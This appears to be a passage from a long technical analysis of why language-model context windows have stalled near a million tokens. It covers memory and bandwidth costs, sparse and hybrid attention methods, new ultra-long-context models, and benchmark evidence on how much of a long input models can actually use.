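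Anthropic's change makes it harder to infer costs from prices. It removed the surcharge from models that were already on sale, which did not shrink their caches. By Pope's formula, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need a cache of at most 333 bytes per token to have no price step below a million tokens. More likely, Anthropic decided to spread the cost of long requests over all its customers or to accept a lower margin on them. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's models earn a gross margin of about 50%. A developer with that margin could charge the normal price for a request that costs twice the average to serve and still break even.

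Google's surcharge does not fit Pope's explanation very well either. If a customer sends Gemini 2.5 Pro 300,000 tokens and gets back 1,000, the surcharge raises the bill from 38.5 cents to 76.5, and only half a cent of the increase comes from the output. Yet the bandwidth cost in Pope's equations comes from writing output, and he says that computation limits the reading of input. Google may be recovering the cost of the whole request through the input price, in which case we can infer little about either cost from the size of the surcharge.

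The 50% surcharge on output is also oddly small. If writing a token with a million tokens of context costs five times as much as with 200,000, the surcharge covers the extra cost only up to 300,000 tokens. Google would lose money on the output of longer requests unless they were rare or its normal margin was large.

Another of Google's prices suggests that each token takes up far more memory. In May 2024 Google charged $4.50 an hour to keep a million tokens of Gemini 1.5 Pro's context ready for reuse. An H100 chip, with 80 GB of memory, rented for about $2 an hour that year, so $4.50 would have rented about 180 GB. If that price was close to Google's cost, each token took up about 180 kB, more than 100 times Pope's estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models are two years apart, and Google runs its own chips. Even allowing for those differences, I wouldn't trust either figure as a measurement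 of the cache, since Google may have set both prices by what customers would pay.

The ordinary prices of input and output give better support for Pope's general point. Claude Sonnet 4's output cost five times as much as its input, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's cost eight times as much. A bandwidth limit would produce this kind of gap, because a model processes many input tokens each time it reads its weights and caches but generates output one token at a time. But the gap also exists for short requests, so it does not show where a window should end.

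### How scarce memory is

The memory shortage itself is well documented. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, described its causes in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Reasoning models and longer contexts then increased the demand for KV caches, but memory prices took about a year to respond, and construction took another three to six months to start. A factory takes two years to build, so he expected no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028. He estimated that memory would account for about 30%, or roughly $180 billion, of the $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

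Ordinary DRAM is a poor substitute for HBM. By Dylan Patel's figures, an HBM4 stack on Nvidia's Rubin chips delivers about 2.5 TB a second, while ordinary DDR5 memory delivers at most 128 GB a second along the same length of chip edge. But a silicon wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte of HBM made for AI displaces several gigabytes of memory for phones and computers.

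AI companies can pay more for memory than smartphone makers can, and they are already buying memory that would have gone into phones. This weakens the claim that no memory is available. Dylan Patel said that the price of DRAM had roughly tripled, to about $12 a gigabyte, and his firm projected that smartphone sales would fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026. He also said that many AI chips do not run with their memory full, because computation, networking or memory bandwidth limits them first.

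Supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips grows 4.1-fold a year. Pope told Patel that HBM was "not getting hugely better", and Nvidia's latest racks partly support this. A GB300 rack has 50% more computing power and 54% more HBM than a GB200 rack but the same bandwidth, so by Pope's formula memory time overtakes computing time at a context a third shorter. Rubin should do better, as Pope puts its bandwidth at about 20 TB a second per chip, compared with 8 for the GB200.

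But demand is growing even faster, with Epoch AI's rough indicators suggesting tenfold growth a year. Over the two years of Latent Space's bet, that would mean about 17 times the bandwidth and 100 times the demand. The estimates are very uncertain, and more efficient models could close much of the gap. While the gap lasts, though, a developer that offers longer contexts has to take the capacity from other customers. Epoch AI calculated that if all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips ran Kimi K2.6, they could write 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, or one-fortieth as many, with inputs 16 times as long (128,000 tokens).

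None of this sets a maximum length for a single request. The average coding request is only about 25,000 tokens, according to figures Epoch AI cites, so a developer could sell a ten-million-token window to the few customers willing to pay for it without raising everyone else's costs. O'Laughlin's mansion is a market of that kind. So far, Anthropic has rationed total use without changing the window. It cut customers' quotas at peak hours in the same spring that it dropped the surcharge on long inputs.

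The timing also makes the shortage less likely to be the main cause. Google held back its ten-million-token Gemini 1.5 Pro because of cost in early 2024, before the shortage raised memory prices. Pope's argument explains that period better, since reading a long cache was expensive even when memory was cheap. After March 2026, the shortage gives developers another reason to delay longer windows.

Latent Space could therefore win its bet even if swyx is wrong about a physical limit. The new factories are due at about the time the bet ends, in March 2028. If the memory shortage is holding windows back, windows should start growing again soon after that, as O'Laughlin's confidence in supply implies. If Pope is right, cheaper memory would not be enough, and developers would also need chips with more bandwidth relative to their computing power, or models that read less of their cache for each token.

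## The case that cheaper attention will lengthen windows

If Pope is right that reading the cache sets the cost of long contexts, a model that reads less of it per token could support a longer window on the same chips. Several developers have built such models since 2025. A model that attends only to selected tokens reads less at each step, but it still has to store the rest in case a later step needs them. Storing less requires compressing the cache or replacing it with something that does not grow with the context.

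### How DeepSeek selects tokens

DeepSeek put a selection method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, into its models in 2025. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes it, each layer gets an indexer, a small scoring network that runs before the main attention. For the token t that the model is processing, the indexer gives every earlier token s a score:

I(t,s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ·kₛ)

Here kₛ is a short key that the indexer keeps for token s, and qⱼ and wⱼ are the query and weight of the indexer's j-th head. Suppose two heads have weights 0.7 and 0.3, and the products of their queries with an earlier token's key are 2 and −1. The formula turns the negative product into zero, so the token scores 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

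The layer then keeps the k tokens with the highest scores and runs full attention over those alone. *Guess-Verify-Refine* (2026) gives k as 2,048. If an agent is calling a function it defined 40,000 tokens ago, a layer can attend to the definition only if the definition's tokens are among those 2,048. The layer makes a new selection for each new token, so text skipped at one step is still available at the next.

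For each token, full attention over 2,048 tokens takes the same compute however long the text is. But *ADIndex* (2026) points out that the indexer scores the entire earlier text for each token, so its total work over an input still grows with the square of the length. The indexer takes little compute only because each score does. DeepSeek gave it few heads, and it can run in 8-bit arithmetic.

DeepSeek's public model files allow a rough comparison with dense attention, in which each token attends to all earlier tokens. One indexer score takes about 8,000 multiplications (64 heads with keys of 128 numbers), while one full attention comparison between two tokens takes about 139,000. The memory figures below assume one byte per number and cover all 61 layers.

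| At one million tokens | Dense attention | DeepSeek Sparse Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Full comparisons per new token, per layer | 1,000,000 | 2,048 |
| Indexer scores per new token, per layer | – | 1,000,000 |
| Multiplications per new token, per layer | 139 billion | 8.5 billion |
| Full comparisons for the whole input, per layer | 500 billion | 2 billion |
| Indexer scores for the whole input, per layer | – | 500 billion |
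| Cache read per new token | 35 GB | 7.9 GB |
| Cache stored | 35 GB | 43 GB |

Each new token requires almost 500 times fewer full comparisons, but the amount of cache the model reads falls only 4.5-fold. By Pope's formula, that 4.5-fold reduction would move the point where memory time overtakes computing time from, say, 200,000 tokens to about 900,000. Storage grows by more than a fifth because the indexer's keys are stored in addition to the ordinary cache.

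Beyond about 35,000 tokens, the indexer does more arithmetic than the attention it selects tokens for. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) also attributes the writing time at long context to the selection step. The arithmetic per written token can fall by at most a factor of 17, however long the text, because one indexer score takes a seventeenth as much arithmetic as a full comparison.

Researchers are therefore trying to reduce the computation and memory that the selection needs. IndexCache runs the indexer in only some layers and reuses its choices in the others. According to Latent Space, removing three quarters of the indexers from an experimental 30-billion-parameter model made it 1.82 times as fast at reading a 200,000-token input and 1.48 times as fast at writing. GLM-5, a much larger Chinese model that uses DeepSeek's method, became about 1.2 times as fast with no loss of quality. At a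 million tokens, removing three quarters of the indexers would reduce the 7.9 GB in the table to about 2 GB. *AttentionIndex* (2026) goes further and replaces the scoring of every token with an approximate search, which may miss some tokens that the full indexer would have picked.

### Storing less

None of these methods shrinks the cache. LMSYS (2026), a group that works on software for running models, explains that the cache for the full context normally has to stay in the chip's fast memory, even though each step uses only a small part of it. The memory fills up before the chip's computing power is fully used, which limits how many users it can serve at once. The group's remedy, HiSparse, more than tripled throughput at 256 simultaneous requests.

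One way to free up fast memory is to move most of the cache out of it. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* proposes splitting the cache between the chip and the computer's ordinary memory, and fetching a selected token only if the chip does not already hold it. With DeepSeek's dimensions, 2,048 tokens take up about 72 MB across all layers. Even if every selected token had to be fetched at every step, a conversation running at 43 tokens a second would need to transfer only about 3 GB a second. So selection can also reduce the cost of a long context by letting cheaper memory hold most of it. But the total to store is the same, and ordinary memory is scarce too.

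#### Compressing the cache

DeepSeek had compressed its cache before it added the indexer. Its models store a single list of 576 numbers per token in each layer, and all the attention heads work from that list. Llama 3 70B stores 2,048 per token in each layer. Kimi K2.6 uses the same kind of compression as DeepSeek, which largely explains why its cache is so much smaller than Llama's.

DeepSeek's V4 models also reduce the number of entries by merging those of neighbouring tokens. If a model merged every four tokens into one entry, a million tokens would need only 250,000 entries, and both the storage and the reading would fall to a quarter. The indexer can score merged entries as it scores single ones, so a model can combine both savings. A merged entry may lose detail, such as which of two similar variable names appeared in a line.

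#### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size state

A more radical method removes the growing cache from most layers. In its simplest form, a linear-attention layer keeps a square grid of numbers S, called its state. For each token, it adds the product of the token's value and key to the grid, S ← S + v·kᵀ, then discards both. To retrieve information, it multiplies the grid by the current query.

If each key and value has 128 numbers, the grid has 16,384 numbers per head, regardless of the text's length. An ordinary cache for one head adds 256 numbers per token, so it outgrows the grid after 64 tokens.

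The drawback is that a grid of this size can keep at most 128 key-value pairs fully separate, and adding more interferes with those already stored. Newer versions such as Gated DeltaNet use the space better, by letting old content fade and by correcting an existing entry instead of adding a second one on top, but the space is still finite.

Most developers therefore combine the two kinds of layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from autumn 2025, use a fixed-size state in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. Qwen3.5, the basis of the small OmniCoder-9B, also alternates between the two kinds. At long lengths, a three-to-one mixture cuts both storage and reading to about a quarter of what full attention in every layer would require.

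A developer could use that saving to offer four million tokens in the memory that one million took before. But eight million would need twice that memory, since the remaining full-attention layers still have a cache that grows with the text. Alex Whedon, a co-founder of the start-up Subquadratic, makes this criticism in a New Stack report that SoylentNews reposted. He says hybrids bring "a scalar benefit", whereas the benefit of a method that avoids quadratic scaling altogether increases as the text gets longer.

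Manifest AI has developed its own recurrent method, Power Retention. TWIML AI's *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman* (2025), a podcast episode with the company's chief executive, cites promised speedups of more than 10-fold in training and 100-fold in use. The company's demonstration model has only three billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about large models.

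### The longest windows of late 2026

Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, a model with a window of four million tokens, on 2 December 2026. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a score of 92.6% at that length on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that involve finding and combining information. Anyone can use the model through a paid interface. According to Subquadratic's *Efficiency is Intelligence*, input costs $0.10 per million tokens, so filling the window costs $0.40. A million tokens of input to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2.

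Two other start-ups claim context windows of ten million tokens. One of them, Refiant AI, launched Protea in July in versions with one, five and ten million. TechCabal's *Refiant AI launches 10 million-token large language model* (2026) reports that Protea was free to use without a waiting list, and that the company also claims an internal prototype with 100 million.

The other is Mirendil, whose Fern 0.1 appeared in October. Mirendil (2026) describes ten million tokens as enough for days of an agent's work. 杨 (2026), in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*, a Chinese news report, equates ten million tokens to nearly 500,000 lines of code. The report also says the company had done a basic check with RULER and would publish full long-context results later. Developers could only apply for early access, and EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools*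 (2026) still listed Fern as "coming soon" in mid-November.

| Model | Announced | Claimed window | Access | Maker's result at full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubQ, first version | May 2026 | 12M | Beta | 92.1% on finding a single fact |
| Protea | July 2026 | 10M | Free, no waiting list | – |
| Fern 0.1 | October 2026 | 10M | Early access on request | – |
| SubQ Savant | December 2026 | 4M | Paid, open to anyone | 92.6% on RULER |

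The first SubQ would have broken Llama 4 Scout's record of ten million tokens, but it never left beta. At launch the company was planning a window of 50 million tokens, but its first generally available model, seven months later, had a window of four million.

In *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents* (Dotson, 2026), Whedon, by then chief executive, said he wanted customers to get used to four million tokens before going further. He also said the businesses Subquadratic works with typically send only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even to models that accept a million.

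#### How to read the factor of 575

Subquadratic says that Savant needs 575 times fewer operations per attention layer than dense attention on a four-million-token input. Subquadratic's chart shows 2.0 quadrillion operations per layer for Savant, compared with 1,157 quadrillion for dense attention.

The factor rises from 23 at 128,000 tokens to 114 at a million, because the work of dense attention grows with the square of the length, while Savant's grows in proportion to it. According to the company, the work of Savant's selection step also grows only in proportion to length, unlike that of DeepSeek's indexer. But the factor covers only the attention layers, and a model does other work for each token. It is also a poor guide to Savant's advantage over rivals that have already given up dense attention.

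Response times are more informative, since they include the whole model. Savant takes 10.28 seconds to begin its answer with one million tokens of input and 45 seconds with four million, which is 4.4 times as long for four times the text. If dense attention took up most of the time, the wait would grow nearly 16-fold. The company's timings therefore fit its claim that the work grows about in proportion to the input.

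Subquadratic's *SubQ 1.1 Small model card*, which describes Savant's predecessor, claims that memory use also grows in proportion to the length of the text. An ordinary KV cache grows the same way, so this claim doesn't imply any saving in memory. If Savant stored 35 kB per token, as Kimi K2.6 does, a full window would need 140 GB, about three quarters of the memory of a GB200 chip.

#### Outside tests

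Appen, a company that evaluates AI models, ran the only outside tests that Subquadratic cites for the predecessor. Appen obtained the code for the attention step and found it 56 times as fast as a standard dense version at a million tokens, according to Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère*. This figure covers only the attention step.

The evidence at 12 million tokens is less clear. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) reports that Savant's predecessor found a hidden fact 98% of the time at that length, and says that Appen verified its benchmark results. Clubic's account is contradictory, because it includes the 98% among Appen's results but also says that Appen tested nothing beyond two million tokens. Even if Appen did confirm the 98%, that would not confirm the 92.6% reported for Savant, which is a newer model.

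Clubic quotes former OpenAI researcher Will Depue as saying that the public evidence did not yet show that Subquadratic had solved the problem of quadratic attention. It also points to Magic.dev, which raised about €430 million in 2024 on similar promises but did not publish results at the context length it claimed. Savant is in a better position than Magic.dev was, because customers can run their own tests.

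### What selection may lose

A model that attends to only 2,048 tokens out of a million skips 99.8% of the text at each step. This does little harm if nearly all the attention weight would have gone to a few tokens, as when the model looks up a function definition, but it could do a lot of harm if the relevant information is spread out. If a task called for equal attention to all million tokens, the selected ones would account for only 0.2% of the weight.

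DeepSeek's indexer also makes one selection for all the attention heads in a layer, although different heads may need different tokens. *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges* (2025) tested this shared selection by comparing it with the tokens that the main attention weighted most heavily. Two ways of calculating the overlap gave closely matching results, which the paper took as a sign that the indexer approximates an exact selection shared by all heads. This is reassuring about the indexer, but it does not show that a shared selection works as well as a separate one for each head.

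Defenders reply that models learn to work with the selection. DeepSeek continued training its previous version with the indexer in place, so the rest of the network could adapt. A token that one layer ignores can also affect the answer through another layer, or through a nearby token that has already taken in its information. The makers of GLM-5 adopted the method for three successive models, which they would hardly have done if it made the models much worse.

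Savant's scores offer some further support. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over several documents, Subquadratic reports 84.5% for Savant and 82.2% for Sonnet 5.5. On Fin-RATE, a test of financial work, Savant scores 52.2 and Sonnet 64.8. The models differ in many other ways, so neither gap isolates the effect of sparse attention.

Savant could also have a serious weakness that the RULER average doesn't show. If it scored 100% on 12 of the 13 tasks, it would need only 3.8% on the last to average 92.6%. Scores are most likely to drop on tasks that require information from all over the text, so separate scores for each task would be more informative than the average.

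### The shortage of long training text

Cheaper attention makes it possible to run a model on ten million tokens, but the model also has to learn to use them, and few texts are that long. By Google's estimate of eight novels per million tokens, a ten-million-token training example would be as long as about 80 novels.

Useful long training examples need connections between distant passages, as when a function in one part of a large codebase depends on a definition in another. Joining unrelated books does not create such connections. A model hardly needs the first 79 novels to predict the next word of the eightieth, so it would learn that distant text rarely matters.

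Subquadratic's experience suggests that such text matters a lot. To build Savant's predecessor, the company replaced the dense attention in an existing open model and extended the context length in stages from 262,000 tokens to two million. It then trained the model on roughly a trillion tokens of books, documents and code repositories. The company found that this training improved long-context retrieval more than anything else it tried. A trillion tokens would make a million examples of a million tokens each.

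Some evidence suggests that models can handle long inputs after training on shorter ones. Subquadratic trained that model mostly at one million tokens, yet reports the 98% score at 12 million. But that score measures finding one planted fact, which is the easiest long-context skill. For the harder RULER tasks, the company's announcement gave a score only at 128,000 tokens.

Attention that takes less compute may also help relieve the shortage. A long-running agent produces a record, sometimes millions of tokens long, in which early decisions affect later steps. Mirendil designed Fern to read such records. Developers can also run more experiments when long inputs take less compute to process. Subquadratic ran more than a hundred experiments to find a balance between long and short tasks, which suggests that training for length can reduce a model's ability elsewhere.

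### What small developers' models say about the frontier

Savant and Protea come from small companies, so they do not disprove the claim behind Latent Space's bet, that leading developers will stay near one million tokens.

A small company can offer a long window more easily than a large one. Subquadratic was refining Savant with 20 design partners at launch, while OpenAI and Google have to reserve memory for a huge number of customers. A start-up may also sell below cost for publicity, so Savant's low price does not prove it is cheap to run. Savant is also below flagship quality, since Subquadratic describes it as approaching the Sonnet class, the middle of Anthropic's range.

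However, the methods seem to be usable in large models and existing ones. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses sparse attention. DeepSeek and Subquadratic both added their methods to existing models through further training, so a large developer might not have to train a new model from scratch.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that more efficient attention doesn't lead directly to longer windows. It has published some of the most efficient attention methods, yet DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the same million-token window as its competitors' models. A developer can use the savings to lower prices or serve more customers instead. If Whedon is right that businesses send only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens at a time, most of them would benefit more from a lower price than from a longer window.

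The largest developers may already have made some of these savings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how attention works in their flagship models. If Pope's estimate of 1.7 kB per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro is roughly right, Google already compresses its cache far more than Kimi K2.6 does. Adopting the published methods might therefore help Google much less than comparisons with dense attention suggest.

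## How much of a long input models can use

A model may accept far more text than it can use. *The million token models* treats the race for larger context windows as over, since five leading models had reached one million tokens by early 2026. It expects developers to compete on how well their models use that space. A May 2026 report on SoylentNews is more critical, saying that every frontier model advertises at least a million tokens but almost none makes good use of them.

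Both sides cite the same test, MRCR v2. The first compares Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 78.3% at a million tokens, with Gemini, which scored 26.3%. The second compares GPT-5.5, which scored 74.0%, with Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 32.2%. So they agree that models with equal windows can score very differently. To find out whether models' use of the window has stalled, we need scores from several dates and some idea of how well such a test measures it.

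The usual measure is effective context length, the input length up to which a model still reaches a chosen accuracy on a particular task. A model's effective length therefore varies with the task and the accuracy required.

### What each test demands

In the simplest test, called the needle in a haystack, the tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. In one example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the question is about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the hidden sentence mentions the best writing tip from a college classmate, so the model can find it by matching words. Leading models had near-perfect scores on such tests by mid-2025, which led many people to think the problem of long inputs was largely solved.

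A variant called NoLiMa removes the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. The hidden sentence states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki to identify the sentence as relevant.

RULER, the test on which Subquadratic reports 92.6% for Savant, has four categories of tasks: retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering (Mai and Attia, 2025, *HELM Long Context*). In a tracing task, the text might set X1 to 7 on one page, X2 to X1 a hundred pages later and X3 to X2 near the end, then ask for X3. An aggregation task might ask for the most frequent words, which requires the model to take in the whole text.

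MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart. The input is a long conversation in which the user has made the same request several times. A very short item could contain these requests, each followed by the text written in reply:

1. a poem about rain
2. a packing list for a hike
3. a poem about rain
4. a poem about snow
5. a poem about rain
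6. a letter about a late train
7. a poem about rain

The model then has to reproduce the third poem about rain, which is the reply to request 5. All four rain poems fit the description equally well, so the model has to keep track of their order and can't rely on matching words alone. This would be a four-needle item. The standard versions have two, four or eight needles and inputs of up to a million tokens.

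A model's score depends partly on the number of needles, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer. A model that found all the needles but picked one at random would score 50% with two needles and 12.5% with eight. If it knew the right one 60% of the time and guessed otherwise, it would score 80% with two and 65% with eight.

GraphWalks uses a network instead of prose. The input is a long list of one-way links between nodes with hexadecimal names, such as a3→7f, 51→7f, 7f→c2, 7f→19, c2→e8 (names shortened here). In the "parents" version, the model has to name every node that links to a given one. For 7f, those are a3 and 51. In the breadth-first search (BFS) version, it has to follow the links outward from a starting node. From a3 it reaches 7f in one step, c2 and 19 in two, and e8 in three. BFS is harder because each step depends on the one before.

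Developers report GraphWalks results as an F1 score, which penalises both missing nodes and wrong ones. If the correct answer has ten nodes and the model lists eight of them plus two wrong ones, its F1 score is 80%.

Questions about long stories come closest to ordinary reading. Fiction.liveBench tests how well models understand stories of up to 192,000 tokens. For example, the answer to a question about what a character knows in the last chapter may depend on who was present in a much earlier scene.

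### Why several lookups fail sooner than one

A model can be very good at finding single facts and still fail at tasks that need several of them. If each lookup succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a task that needs five lookups will get all of them right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). To get all five right 95% of the time, the model would need to succeed on each lookup about 99% of the time.

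Small losses at longer lengths therefore grow into large ones. Suppose an invented model finds a fact 99% of the time in 8,000 tokens and loses one percentage point with each doubling of the input:

| Input length (tokens) | One lookup | Five in a row | Twenty in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 64,000 | 96% | 82% | 44% |
| 128,000 | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 1,024,000 | 92% | 66% | 19% |

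If we require 80% accuracy, this model's effective context length is more than a million tokens for single facts, between 64,000 and 128,000 for chains of five, and just over 8,000 for chains of twenty. A developer could truthfully advertise the million-token figure even though a customer with a twenty-step task could use only about 8,000 tokens at that accuracy.

Real errors are not fully independent. A model that checks its work can recover from a failed lookup, but in a breadth-first search, missing one node early can make it miss every node reachable only through that one.

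### Epoch AI's 80% measure

Epoch AI used two benchmarks, Fiction.liveBench and the two-needle version of MRCR, to estimate effective context lengths for models released up to June 2025. It reported that the input length at which top models reach 80% accuracy had risen more than 250-fold in nine months.

For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the length at which the line crosses 80%. For example, a model that scored 90% at 8,000 tokens and 84% at 64,000 would lose two points with each doubling of input length and reach 80% at 256,000 tokens. Epoch AI then averaged the lengths from the two benchmarks. If a model had results on only one, Epoch AI estimated the other length from the general relationship between the two benchmarks.

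| Model | Release | Stated window | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sep 2024 | 2M | 6,900 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 200k | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 10M | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 1M | 2,400 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 200k | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 1M | 877,000 |

The stated window was a very poor guide to effective length. Llama 4 Scout, which has the longest window in Epoch AI's data, fell to 80% at about 460 tokens, or 0.005% of its window. OpenAI's o3 had a window one-fiftieth as large but an effective length about 270 times Scout's. *The million token models* mentions independent tests in which Scout's recall degrades only past a million tokens. Those tests were presumably much easier, since a model can find one distinctive sentence in a text it cannot otherwise follow.

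Much of the improvement seems to have come from reasoning. o1 and o3 reasoned before answering, while GPT-4.1 did not. Epoch AI also lists some models twice, with one entry marked "8k", apparently for an allowance of 8,000 reasoning tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 13,500 tokens in the marked entry and 2,600 in the other. For one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 142,000 and 18,400.

#### Where the factor of 250 comes from

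The best model of June 2025 had an effective length only 128 times that of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The larger figure fits Epoch AI's trend line, which rises 3,000-fold a year, or about 260-fold over the 254 days between those two models. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 200-fold to 20,000-fold a year, so the rise over those 254 days could have been from 40-fold to nearly 1,000-fold.

Even the factor of 128 depends heavily on one model, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before that version, the highest figure was 142,000, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was 21 times the figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

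The last figure, 877,000 tokens, is also an extrapolation. It is the average of the lengths from two benchmarks, MRCR and Fiction.liveBench. If the MRCR length was no longer than the model's window of 1,048,576 tokens, the Fiction.liveBench length must have been at least 705,000, nearly four times as long as the longest story in that test.

The method is noisy. Two entries that, judging by their names, are both for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro have results of 122,500 and 13,600 tokens. When accuracy falls slowly, a small change in the scores moves the crossing point a long way. In the example above, a score of 87% instead of 84% at 64,000 tokens would move the crossing point from 256,000 tokens to 8.2 million.

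The choice of two needles also affects the result. Epoch AI acknowledges that on the eight-needle version, the June Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at the 8,000-token setting, which is less than 1% of its window. The same model could use most of its window according to the test that includes the two-needle version as one half.

None of this changes the direction of the trend. From o1 to o3, OpenAI's best figure rose more than sixfold in four months while the context window stayed at 200,000 tokens. But estimating a precise growth rate would require more models and longer tests than Epoch AI had.

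### Context rot in 2025

But a month later, Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families, and found that their accuracy became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. People call this decline context rot.

A longer input often makes the task itself harder. A larger GraphWalks network, for example, has more links to follow. The strength of Chroma's study was that it kept the question and answer the same and added only irrelevant text. It tested eight input lengths and placed the hidden sentence in eleven positions. Chroma made 194,480 requests across all the conditions, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

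In the first experiment, Chroma wrote eight hidden sentences for each question, some close to the question's wording and some only loosely related. The stronger models found even the loosely related sentences in short inputs. Their accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, and it fell faster for the loosely related sentences. Since the same models had answered the same questions correctly in short inputs, the added length must have caused the failures.

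Chroma then added distractors, sentences on the same topic that did not answer the question. When the question asked for the best writing tip from a classmate, for example, one distractor gave the best tip from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger drops on longer inputs. Claude models were more likely to reply that they could not find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

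The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference in the first experiment. This conflicts with the common claim, which *The million token models* repeats, that models give too little weight to the middle of their input. The problem may appear in other tasks, but moving important text to the beginning or end would not have helped in this one.

Chroma has a commercial interest in the result because it works on retrieval, which means searching for relevant passages and sending only those to the model. But it published the code needed to repeat the experiments. Its suggestion that performance drops even more in real applications is plausible, but Chroma didn't test it.

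Chroma's findings are compatible with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI relies on the same decline when it looks for the length at which accuracy has fallen to 80%. Each new model can get worse as inputs get longer, yet stay reliable up to a greater length than the model before it. The 18 models are now old, and Chroma tested each group only once, so we can't tell from its results whether context rot is shrinking.

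### OpenAI's scores in 2026

OpenAI's results on the eight-needle version of MRCR v2 show how much the input length at which its models fail changed in one year. In April, OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in eight length bands. Its *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, reports the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its September announcement reports those for GPT-6 Astra.

| Input length (tokens) | GPT-5.4 (March) | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
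|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K–8K | 97.3% | 98.1% | – | – |
| 8K–16K | 91.4% | 93.0% | – | – |
| 16K–32K | 97.2% | 96.5% | – | – |
| 32K–64K | 90.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| 64K–128K | 86.0% | 83.1% | – | – |
| 128K–256K | 79.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
| 256K–512K | 57.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512K–1M | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differ by less than three points in every band up to 128,000 tokens. In the three bands above that, GPT-5.5 leads by 8, 24 and 37 points. A general improvement would probably have raised scores on short inputs too, so this pattern suggests that OpenAI improved the model's use of long inputs in particular.

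The scores are somewhat noisy. GPT-5.5 did better at 128K–256K than at 64K–128K, even though the inputs were longer, so a gap of two or three points between models means little. GPT-5.6 Sol was level with GPT-5.5 in the longest band.

By the 80% standard, GPT-5.4 could handle inputs of up to about 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol up to about 512,000, and Astra the whole range up to a million. The usable length grew eightfold in six months, while the stated window stayed at about a million tokens. In June 2025, the best model in Epoch AI's data reached 8,000 tokens on an eight-needle test. Epoch AI took that score from another tester and does not say whether it used version 2 of the test, so the comparison is loose, but only an enormous error in the setup could explain a more than hundredfold difference.

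OpenAI made both the test and the models, and ran the evaluations at high reasoning settings that many customers will not pay for. It gave a GraphWalks score when it announced GPT-5.6 but not when it announced Astra, so we can't tell from its figures whether Astra's jump from 73.8% to 96.3% carries over to tasks with several dependent steps. Willison thought the result might mean OpenAI had overcome one of the lasting difficulties with long context.

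Of the cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Luna, the smallest in the family, scored 41.3% in both of the longest bands, far behind the flagship. The mid-priced Terra scored 89.6% and 72.5%, close to the flagship.

### Claude's rise and fall on MRCR

Scores for Anthropic's models have both risen and fallen. When it launched Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a score of 76% on the eight-needle test at one million tokens, compared with 18.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing at random among the eight candidates would score 12.5% on average, only six points below Sonnet 4.5.

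Later accounts give 78.3% for Opus 4.6. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists that figure alongside 65.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between 76% and 78.3% may come from the reasoning setting, and it is too small to affect any comparison here.

Sources seem to use different labels for the same length ranges. AI Insight Log lists GPT-5.4's 36.6% as a score "at 1M", while OpenAI reports the same number for 512K–1M. Likewise, some sources use "256K" for OpenAI's 128K–256K range. Subquadratic's claim of 83% for its first SubQ model is harder to compare, because the report on SoylentNews gives neither the length nor the number of needles.

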